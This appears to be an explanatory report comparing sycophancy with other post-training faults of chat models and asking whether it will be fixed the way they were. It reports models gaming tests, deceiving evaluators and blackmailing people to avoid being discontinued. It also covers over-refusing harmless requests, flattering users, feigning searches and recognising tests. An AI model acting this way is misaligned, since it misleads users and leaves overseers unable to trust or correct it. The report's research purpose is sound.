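# Sycophancy compared with other faults of language-model post-training

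## How post-training shapes a chat model and leaves side effects

A language model is sycophantic when it fits a response to the user's beliefs, wishes or self-image in ways that make the response less accurate or candid. For example, it may agree with a user who is mistaken, or praise weak work because the user wrote it. Other recurring faults of chat models include overlong answers, refusals of harmless requests, overused words and phrases, and false statements given as fact. People who expect sycophancy to disappear often treat these other faults as precedents. Judging that comparison requires some knowledge of post-training, which is all the training done to turn a model that has learned to predict text into an assistant.

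### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjust the network's weights so that it gives a high probability to whichever token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it is trained to continue documents, not to answer people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a plausible continuation because a page containing the first question might be a list of similar ones.

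Making the model better at prediction would not fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions are different objectives. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it half the time.

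Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair prompts with good answers written by people or existing models, and continue training the model on these examples. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the examples are formatted as conversations, with special markers showing where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. Training typically counts only errors in predicting the assistant's part, so the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate users. After this step, the model answers the question about France with "Paris".

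Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one answer per prompt, token by token. It doesn't contrast better answers with worse ones or give examples of what to avoid.

Preference tuning is the part of post-training that rewards responses that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Developers have the fine-tuned model generate two or more responses to a prompt, then ask an evaluator which is best. In this report, "evaluator" means whoever or whatever scores a response, whether a paid rater, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, or another model. Comparisons are attractive because most people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

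A comparison carries little information. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, developers often keep only the choice itself. Lambert notes that the chosen response may be incorrect, since every option may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers they hired and their own researchers, rather than to human values at large. A model can judge the responses instead, which is cheaper at scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the preferences may then inherit the judge's biases.

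### The reward model

Reinforcement learning generates far more responses than people could compare by hand. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the evaluators' choices and to express each prediction as a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)\big)}{\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)\big)+\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

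Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The left-hand side is the probability that an evaluator who sees the prompt picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The reward model gives each response $y$ a single number as its score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the model's weights, which training adjusts. The exponential function $\exp$ turns every score into a positive number, so that the fraction can serve as a probability. The last expression rewrites the fraction more compactly using the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to one between zero and one.

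Equal scores give even odds, and the prediction moves towards certainty as the gap between them widens. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The reward model is typically the fine-tuned language model again, with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of text. To fit it, developers go through the recorded comparisons and minimize the average of

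$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the response the evaluator chose and $y_r$ the one the evaluator rejected. This quantity is large when the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to zero when the chosen response is well ahead.

The formula does not include the evaluator's reasons. Suppose an evaluator picks a response because it is correct, but it is also longer than the alternative and neatly laid out. The fitted reward model may then reward correctness, length, layout or some mixture, depending on what best predicts choices across the whole dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one way that quirks of the data reach the reward model, which can come to rely on a feature as a shortcut when it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones.

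### Maximizing the score

With a reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each complete response, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats. The goal of the whole procedure is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

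The symbol $\pi$ stands for the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, so the first term is the average score of the model's responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the language model from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model but limits how much training can raise the score.

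Rafailov and colleagues explain why the penalty is there. A reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it has seen, and a language model that wanders far from that text can collect high scores that mean nothing. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective even has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

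The formula multiplies the probability that the starting model gave to a response by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing this directly would mean summing over every possible response, so developers approach it by trial and update. The factor does not depend on why a score is high, so a feature that the reward model favours for a bad reason can become more frequent along with the good ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy.

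The score is a proxy reward, which training maximizes in place of the quality it stands for. The sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, a variant that uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rearranges the solution above so that the language model's own probabilities define the score, and trains the model directly on the comparisons. A second variant, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, keeps the cycle of generating, scoring and updating but replaces the reward model with a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests.

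Commercial developers repeat these steps, collecting new comparisons, refitting reward models and training again, and they combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the considerations behind the rewards for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals shape the resulting model, and developers keep experimenting with new signals.

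### Artifacts, and five faults

An artifact is a regular behaviour that training produced and nobody intended. This definition excludes occasional slips, habits that developers asked for (even if they irritate users), and behaviour that comes from parts of a chat product other than the trained model. Lambert observes that some notorious refusals also reflected the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and that many products add separate filters for prompts and responses.

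*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a clear example of a side effect. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality on request, using a reward meant to encourage a playful style. The reward unintentionally scored responses higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The models then mentioned them more often, including in conversations without the Nerdy setting.

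Excess length is a more familiar fault. A user asks whether avocados belong in the fridge. "Once they're ripe, yes" would be enough, but the model explains how fruit ripens, lists storage methods under a heading, adds a paragraph on food waste and offers to plan the week's meals. The information may all be true, but the user has to search it for the answer. Some questions need long responses, so "length bias" means a preference for longer responses beyond what the added content justifies. Strictly, an evaluator has this bias, and a model learns from it to write responses that are too long.

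Over-refusal is declining harmless requests. For example, a wedding photographer might ask for advice on shooting a bride and groom in dim light, and the model might reply that it cannot help with plans to harm people. Lambert reproduces a similar real exchange in which a chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. The opposite error, under-refusal, is answering harmful requests.

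A stylistic tic is a word, phrase or layout that a model uses far more often than the task calls for. For example, a model might open both a birthday toast and a lease summary with "Certainly!" and use the phrase "a testament to" in each. Any single response may look fine, so a reader may need to see many responses to notice the tic.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model gives as fact and that is plausible enough to mislead. For example, a user might ask when a small town's library opened, and the model might name a day in May and the mayor who cut the ribbon. In fact, the library opened in the autumn, and the town never had a mayor of that name. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each attempt, when it could have abstained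 by answering "I don't know".

Two exchanges illustrate different forms of sycophancy. In one, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "I don't think so, I'm pretty sure it's Sydney," but offers no evidence. The model apologizes and agrees that the capital is Sydney. In the other, a user pastes in the opening chapter of a novel and mentions having worked on it for three years. The model calls the chapter masterful and the voice unforgettable, but doesn't mention that the name of the narrator's sister changes halfway through. It readily points out this flaw when someone else submits the same chapter as a stranger's work.

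Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, classify sycophancy by whether it concerns what the user believes, as in the Australian exchange, or who the user is, as in the novelist's. Neither kind requires open agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave chat models famous poems credited to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The models could name the right poet when asked directly, but they often went along with the user's mistake without mentioning it. Sycophancy can also go beyond pleasantries, as in a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI describes as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them towards impulsive acts.

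In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain, but the technical term does not imply a motive. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume no intention behind it, and this report uses the word the same way. The term still implies a loss of accuracy or candour. A model is not sycophantic when it changes its answer because the user has supplied a good reason, or when it praises a good chapter.

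## The argument that sycophancy will be fixed because similar faults were

Developers have worked for years on the other faults of chat models, and their record suggests a forecast for sycophancy. Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Post-training has given chat models several artifacts, among them excess length, over-refusal, stylistic tics and hallucination.
2. Developers have got rid of most of these at modest cost.
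3. Sycophancy is an artifact of the same kind.
4. So developers will probably get rid of sycophancy too, and its presence in current models says little about any deeper approval-seeking.

"Deeper approval-seeking" means a learned tendency to pursue approval by whatever behaviour earns it, as opposed to a habit of agreeing and praising. The conclusion makes one claim about whether sycophancy will be fixed and another about its cause, and either could be right without the other. A developer might suppress flattery with a simple patch even though it came from a training flaw that would do more damage in a more capable model. Or sycophancy might last for decades simply because users enjoy it and companies want to keep their users.

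The next section sets a standard for "got rid of" in premise 2, and the four sections after it apply that standard to length, refusals, tics and hallucination. The measurements of sycophancy, the flaws in human feedback and the ways a model can exploit an evaluator are all relevant to premise 3. The section on faults inherited from pretraining is also relevant to premise 1, since some of these faults may begin before post-training. The argument also assumes that a suppressed fault does not come back in another form, which a later section examines.

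### Supporters and critics

The four steps are a reconstruction. The nearest published argument is Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's experience with other kinds of misbehaviour and doesn't mention sycophancy. Leike recalls that early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning gamed test cases and deceived evaluators, and that most would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. In response, Anthropic added some supervised examples, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling. Harmful behaviour by models acting as agents then fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Leike's main lesson is that simple interventions work very well.

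The evidence comes largely from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Leike considers this the best measure available but a very imperfect one. He adds that alignment is still in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. The track record therefore covers faults that a competent reader can recognize, including blatant sycophancy. Anyone who knows the capital of Australia can see the mistake when a model changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney to agree with a user, so a developer could warn raters about such answers, show them examples and add prompts that tend to provoke the behaviour. This remedy is much less promising when a model praises a flawed proof that the rater cannot follow.

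OpenAI's handling of an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 also makes sycophancy look like an ordinary defect. The company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous version the next day. Willison (2025), quoting OpenAI's account, groups the episode with "behavioral bugs". But restoring an old version leaves in place whatever sycophancy that version had. The fault was also easy to miss. OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trials with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

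Critics of the argument are easier to find. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI systems, treats sycophancy as a learned objective that "requires objective-level fixes rather than better instructions". It argues that agreement often scores better than disagreement when training maximizes approval, so models gradually internalize agreeableness as a goal. It adds that sycophantic answers look cooperative and so pass standard tests of helpfulness. The point about tests is a serious problem for premise 2's "modest cost", because developers can't easily remove behavior that scores well on their tests. The claim about goals is harder to establish, because a model with a habit of agreeing and a model that pursues approval would give the same answers to most prompts.

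*Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of labels that reward affirmation, and takes OpenAI's reversal as a sign that it is not a rare edge case. A predictable fault may still be easy to fix, but Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University says in *Stanford Expert* (2026) that while targeted interventions might bring small improvements, a full solution would take more substantial changes to how developers build and train models. Sharma and colleagues similarly saw evidence in their experiments of a need for scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge outputs they could not reliably judge alone.

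### Choosing a reference class

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its use of similar past cases, a respected way to forecast. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, the members privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also rated this team slightly below average, and it took another eight years to finish the book.

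The members had taken what Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called the inside view, forecasting from the details of their own plan. The outside view starts from the record of similar past cases, called a reference class, and then adjusts for details. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. This mistake could lead a researcher absorbed in the mechanics of sycophancy to overestimate how hard it is to fix, or a developer with a promising remedy to underestimate it.

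Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and defends the outside view on general grounds, provided that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. That choice is hard because any single case belongs to many classes, and the classes can have different base rates, or frequencies of the outcome in question. The textbook, for example, was a new curriculum, a government project and a book by several authors. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem, which Hájek (2007) discusses in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once. Those tools do not solve it for an individual case such as the future of sycophancy.

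In premise 3, sycophancy is a chatbot quirk like padding, pet phrases and OpenAI's goblins. Developers notice an irritating habit, find the data or reward that causes it, and retrain the model. If most quirks have been fixed this way, sycophancy probably will be too.

A second class consists of reward exploits, in which a system earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a model may write a program that passes its tests without solving the underlying problem. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), some researchers classify sycophancy this way, as "specification gaming". The base rate of fixes for this class depends on whether each loophole counts as a separate fault, because developers may close one loophole after another while the pressure to find loopholes remains.

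Sycophancy also resembles a problem in human institutions, where people often depend on the approval of those they are supposed to judge or advise. A teacher whose contract depends on student ratings has a reason to mark generously, and a consultant has a reason to approve of the client's plan. The usual countermeasures, such as anonymous marking or auditors whom the audited manager cannot dismiss, limit the temptation by changing who holds power over whom, but they don't remove it. This comparison suggests that sycophancy will need permanent management. Its obvious weakness is that developers can adjust a model's weights, and there is no equivalent way to retrain a person.

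Neither of these two rival classes has an agreed list of cases or test of success, so neither gives a number to compare with the record of chatbot quirks. Averaging all three classes would not help much, because choosing the weights requires the same judgment about which resemblance matters.

### A worked estimate

Suppose, then, that the four comparison faults are the right reference class. A simple way to turn their record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If $s$ of $n$ past trials were successes, the probability that the next is a success is

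$$P(\text{next success}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

Here $p$ is the unknown chance of success on each trial. The rule averages over every possible value of $p$, giving more weight to those that fit the record well. The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and that all values of $p$ were equally likely beforehand (Zabell 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more initial weight on values of $p$ near zero and one and leads to the estimate $(s+\tfrac{1}{2})/(n+1)$.

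With four comparison faults, $n$ is 4 and $s$ is the number that count as fixed:

| Faults counted as fixed | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The choice of prior changes the estimate by at most 0.07, but the definition of "fixed" can change it by far more. If a fault counts as fixed only when a model no longer has any tendency to produce it, perhaps none of the four qualifies, and the estimated chance that sycophancy will be fixed is 0.17. If it's enough that users seldom notice the fault, three might qualify, and the chance is 0.67.

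The definition of success also has to be the same for past faults as for sycophancy. Counting past successes by the lenient standard gives a 0.67 chance that users will seldom notice sycophancy, not a 0.67 chance that models will stop being sycophantic. The conclusion's diagnosis about deeper approval-seeking needs something closer to the stricter standard.

The rule also cannot show that sycophancy belongs with the other four, because the calculation assumes premise 3. Zabell explains that the formula also follows from exchangeability, together with an even spread of probability over the possible numbers of successes. Outcomes are exchangeable when swapping them leaves the probability of the whole pattern unchanged. For the five faults, this means that "everything gets fixed except sycophancy" must be as likely as "everything gets fixed except excess length". Anyone with a reason to think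 sycophancy is harder to fix will reject that.

Four cases are few, and these four are less informative than four independent ones would be. They arose in the same companies' models, from similar data and training methods, and the same staff often worked on them. In the extreme case, one shared cause means that all four faults get fixed or none does, so the record amounts to a single trial. Four successes then give an estimate of 2/3 instead of 5/6, and four failures give 1/3 instead of 1/6. The record is presumably worth somewhere between one trial and four.

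If sycophancy and the other faults all had the same cause, the argument would be stronger, because whatever removed the others should also remove sycophancy. But then sycophancy should already have declined along with them, and researchers can check whether it has.

### When an analogy carries weight

The number of similar faults that were fixed is weak evidence that sycophancy will be fixed too, unless there is some reason to think the faults are alike in relevant ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments: two things are similar in known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably or plausibly has it too. There is no acceptable rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones, and counting similarities certainly isn't one. The entry borrows an example from the philosopher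 Peter Achinstein, in which the relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody should infer that congruent line segments do.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed two conditions for an acceptable argument by analogy. The known similarities should be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the two cases should not differ in any essential property. Physicists once usefully compared heat to a flowing fluid, but on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls her conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in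 the laboratory and inferred that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. He then called for an experiment.

Paul Bartha's more flexible version has two requirements. The shared features must be clearly connected to the feature of interest in the familiar case, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the new case. Here the feature of interest is that developers could remove the fault, so a common origin in post-training is relevant only if it helped to make the older faults removable. The common origin is itself in dispute. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, whereas *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* singles it out among model failures because it often grows during preference-based training. *LLMs as High-Dimensional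 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) also treats sycophancy as an artifact of such training, but it attributes hallucination mainly to the process of generating text. If that contrast is right, the history of hallucination is weak evidence about whether sycophancy will be fixed.

Some analogical arguments aim to show only that an idea deserves investigation, and the older faults are similar enough to sycophancy for that. Concluding that sycophancy will probably be fixed also requires an account of what made the older faults tractable. One likely reason is that developers could detect them without knowing much about the user. For example, a program can count the words in a response no matter who asked the question. But to tell whether "you're right" is sycophantic, a grader has to know what the user said and whether it was true.

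## What counts as eliminating a fault

How many of the older faults developers have fixed depends on what counts as a fix. Analysts control for a fault when they subtract its effect from a measurement, though the model still produces it. Developers suppress a fault when they limit it in the output, for example with a line in the system prompt or a filter, but leave its cause in place. They remove a fault when they eliminate its cause, so that the model no longer produces it.

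Different changes may produce the same rise in a model's scores. Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant that ends nearly every answer with a needless offer, such as "Shall I plan the week's menu?" Graders mark answers out of 100 and deduct eight points for the offer. Over three months, the assistant's average rises from 72 to 80. The evaluation team may have begun cutting the offers before grading, to compare only the recipes, in which case users still see them. An engineer may have told the assistant in the system prompt not to make offers, and they will come back when a colleague shortens the prompt. Or the company may have discovered that its raters had favoured answers with offers, collected new comparisons without that bias, and retrained the assistant from an earlier copy.

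Controlling for a fault is useful for comparing models on something else, but it does nothing for users, so it isn't a fix. Suppressing the fault might count as one, depending on how reliably it stays suppressed.

### Seven tests

A developer who says that a fault is gone should be able to show the following:

1. The fault is rare in real use as well as on the benchmark. People who write benchmarks pick prompts for difficulty or convenience, and users type other things.
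2. It stays rare on new prompts, and on variants of old ones, that the developer did not use to tune the fix. Otherwise the model may have learned the test items and kept the habit.
3. It stays away in later versions and after further training, since new data or a new reward can bring it back.
4. It does not return when someone takes off a prompt instruction or a filter. If it does, every product built without that safeguard will have the fault.
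5. The opposite error has not grown. A model that answers everything never refuses a harmless request, but it also helps with harmful ones.
6. No neighbouring fault has grown, because the same training pressure may have found another outlet.
7. The developer has identified the cause and taken it out. Without this, there is little reason to expect the next model to be free of the fault.

The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models show how a fault can pass some of these tests and fail others. Mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped in March 2026 because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, a product setting, and not because the model changed. OpenAI also removed the reward that had favoured the creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. Earlier models' outputs had been reaching the fine-tuning data, and models could relearn the habit from them without the reward.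 But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting.

OpenAI resorted to suppressing the tendency in Codex, its coding tool, by instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The company also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone could check whether the tendency was still there. Finding the cause therefore did not fix the model already in training, and the clean-up can be tested only on models trained after it.

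### What outsiders can check

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can write new prompts and look for the opposite error and related faults. Outsiders can also compare versions as long as the developer keeps the old ones available. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that developers' published reports on new models go out of date as they change the models after release, which is a reason to keep making these comparisons. Outsiders can remove an instruction when the developer permits it, as with Codex, or when the model's weights are public. They can't remove a filter that runs on the developer's own servers.

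Two of the tests depend mostly on the developer, because outsiders rarely see enough of the training data and rewards to establish a cause, and conversations with users are private. The lack of access to conversations is a serious limitation, because real conversations are much better evidence than hard prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. Among kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before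 did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

The replay method can also fail. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, a fault in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their replay set-up and the live product.

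Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024, as a rough substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer OpenAI models. Their estimates were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for faults tied to agentic work, where a model uses tools over many steps. They did not track sycophancy, though its rate in ordinary conversation should be among the easier ones to estimate.

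Informal checks are weaker still. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of unsuccessful attempts to get OpenAI's models to mention a goblin in simple one-question chats. But a fault can be common in one part of a product and almost absent elsewhere. Before OpenAI retired it, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per response as the rest of the traffic.

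### How test scores mislead

Small tests miss rare faults. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance that $n$ independent answers contain no example of it is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A thousand clean answers therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. At 0.3%, a billion answers would include three million faulty ones.

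Models can also recognize tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often in the format, such as exam-style questions. A model's ability to recognize tests makes a good score harder to trust, although it doesn't prove that the model behaves better on them.

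Fixed test sets also become less reliable over time. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* that a list of harmless prompts that once caused refusals may not contain the words that trigger refusals in a newer model. They add that the list may leak into training data, so that the model learns to answer those particular prompts. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, warns that repairs aimed at known prompts can make a model only "seemingly safe".

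Pu and colleagues' remedy, OverBench, uses new prompts for each model. They train a small classifier to predict which prompts the model will refuse, find the words that drive those predictions, and have another model write harmless requests around those words. They produced 450,000 prompts for 25 models this way, which shows that a fresh supply of prompts that provoke refusals is feasible. They argue that old tests decay but don't measure the decay, which they could have done by running one old test on successive versions of a model. Because the method seeks out prompts likely to cause refusals, its refusal rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused. It also doesn't test for the opposite error, complying with harmful requests.

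Broader evidence on how benchmarks age is mixed. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gaps between the five best models on each of 60 benchmarks, mostly of ability, were larger than chance would produce. On 29 of them, the top scores were so close that the benchmark could barely separate the models. This was true of 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those over five, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four benchmarks had secret questions. Scores can also bunch together when all the models are equally bad, so a plateau alone doesn't show that developers have solved anything.

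Questions that every good model answers correctly can inflate a model's score even without a leak. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis removed such questions from its test of factual recall and hallucination, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) calculates a net score by adding points for correct answers, subtracting points for wrong ones and giving zero for refusals to answer. On a test of 100 questions, 40 of them trivial, a model that gets the trivial ones right and splits the other 60 evenly between right and wrong scores 40. Without the trivial questions it scores zero. Leaks do not seem to have distorted this benchmark, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

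A benchmark may cover only one form of a fault. A test that counts how often a model changes its answer from Canberra to Sydney when asked for Australia's capital will not detect inflated praise for a novel, which is one reason sycophancy benchmarks can disagree. An average can also hide differences between subjects. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A fix can also reduce a fault in areas it didn't target. After adding new guidance data to training, Anthropic saw half as much sycophancy about relationships in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6, along with improvements in other domains.

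### How strict to be

An engineer could fairly object that nothing passes all seven tests permanently. Bridges still fail occasionally and spelling checkers still miss errors, yet people call those problems solved. Akhtar and colleagues allow that top scores near a benchmark's ceiling may reflect real mastery when the benchmark is valid and measures something clearly defined. A repair can also work before anyone understands why.

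The objection is right that zero is the wrong target. A better threshold depends on the harm that remains:

$$H = \sum_{c} n_c\, p_c\, h_c$$

Here $c$ is a kind of conversation, $n_c$ is the number of such conversations, $p_c$ is the share that show the fault, and $h_c$ is the average harm from one case, allowing for the chance that the user notices and corrects it. A developer could call a fault eliminated when $H$ is too small to justify more work and no kind of conversation has a high $p_c h_c$. The second condition keeps a few dangerous conversations from being overlooked among a vast number of harmless ones. The seven tests show whether the estimates of $p_c$ are sound and likely to last, and a fault that does more harm per case should have to pass more of them. This threshold suits the forecast that sycophancy will be fixed, but not the diagnosis about deeper approval-seeking.

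For a tic, $h_c$ is tiny. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming", and the annoyance comes from repetition. A reasonable limit would be the rate at which regular users stop noticing the word, perhaps twice its rate in good human writing on the same tasks. A prompt instruction is an acceptable way to reach that limit, since little is lost if it fails. By this standard, the tic could count as eliminated in Codex even though it remained in GPT-5.5.

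Sycophancy needs several limits because its harm varies so much. Overpraising one limerick in a hundred may be tolerable, but agreeing with someone who wants to stop taking prescribed heart medication could be fatal, and even one case in 100,000 such conversations might be too many. By the same $3/n$ rule, showing that the rate is below that level would take about 300,000 relevant conversations without a failure. An instruction that a developer might later drop is not enough for cases like these.

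Developers also cannot wait for complaints to reveal sycophancy, although that is how OpenAI first noticed its models' verbal tics. The Decoder's *“Daddy”, “Master”, “Guru”* reports on an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found rare cases where the exchange undermined a user's ability to make decisions. Those users at first rated the conversations positively. A threshold for sycophancy therefore has to rest on the judgement of someone who knows what a candid answer would have been. Developers should publish the threshold before they see the results, since they benefit from a lenient one.

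## Length bias

Length is the easiest of the four comparison faults to measure. Early researchers noticed that responses grew longer during RLHF, but they mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of the apparent improvement came only from longer responses.

### How much of the reward was length

The experiments used Llama models with seven billion parameters, trained on three public datasets of paired responses. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question-and-answer sites and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a model wrote both responses in each conversation and was prompted to be unhelpful when writing the worse one.

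To separate length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average scores before and after training within each bucket. The share of the improvement that did not come from length is

$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{ after}}-\bar r_b^{\text{ before}}\big)}{\bar r^{\text{ after}}-\bar r^{\text{ before}}}$$

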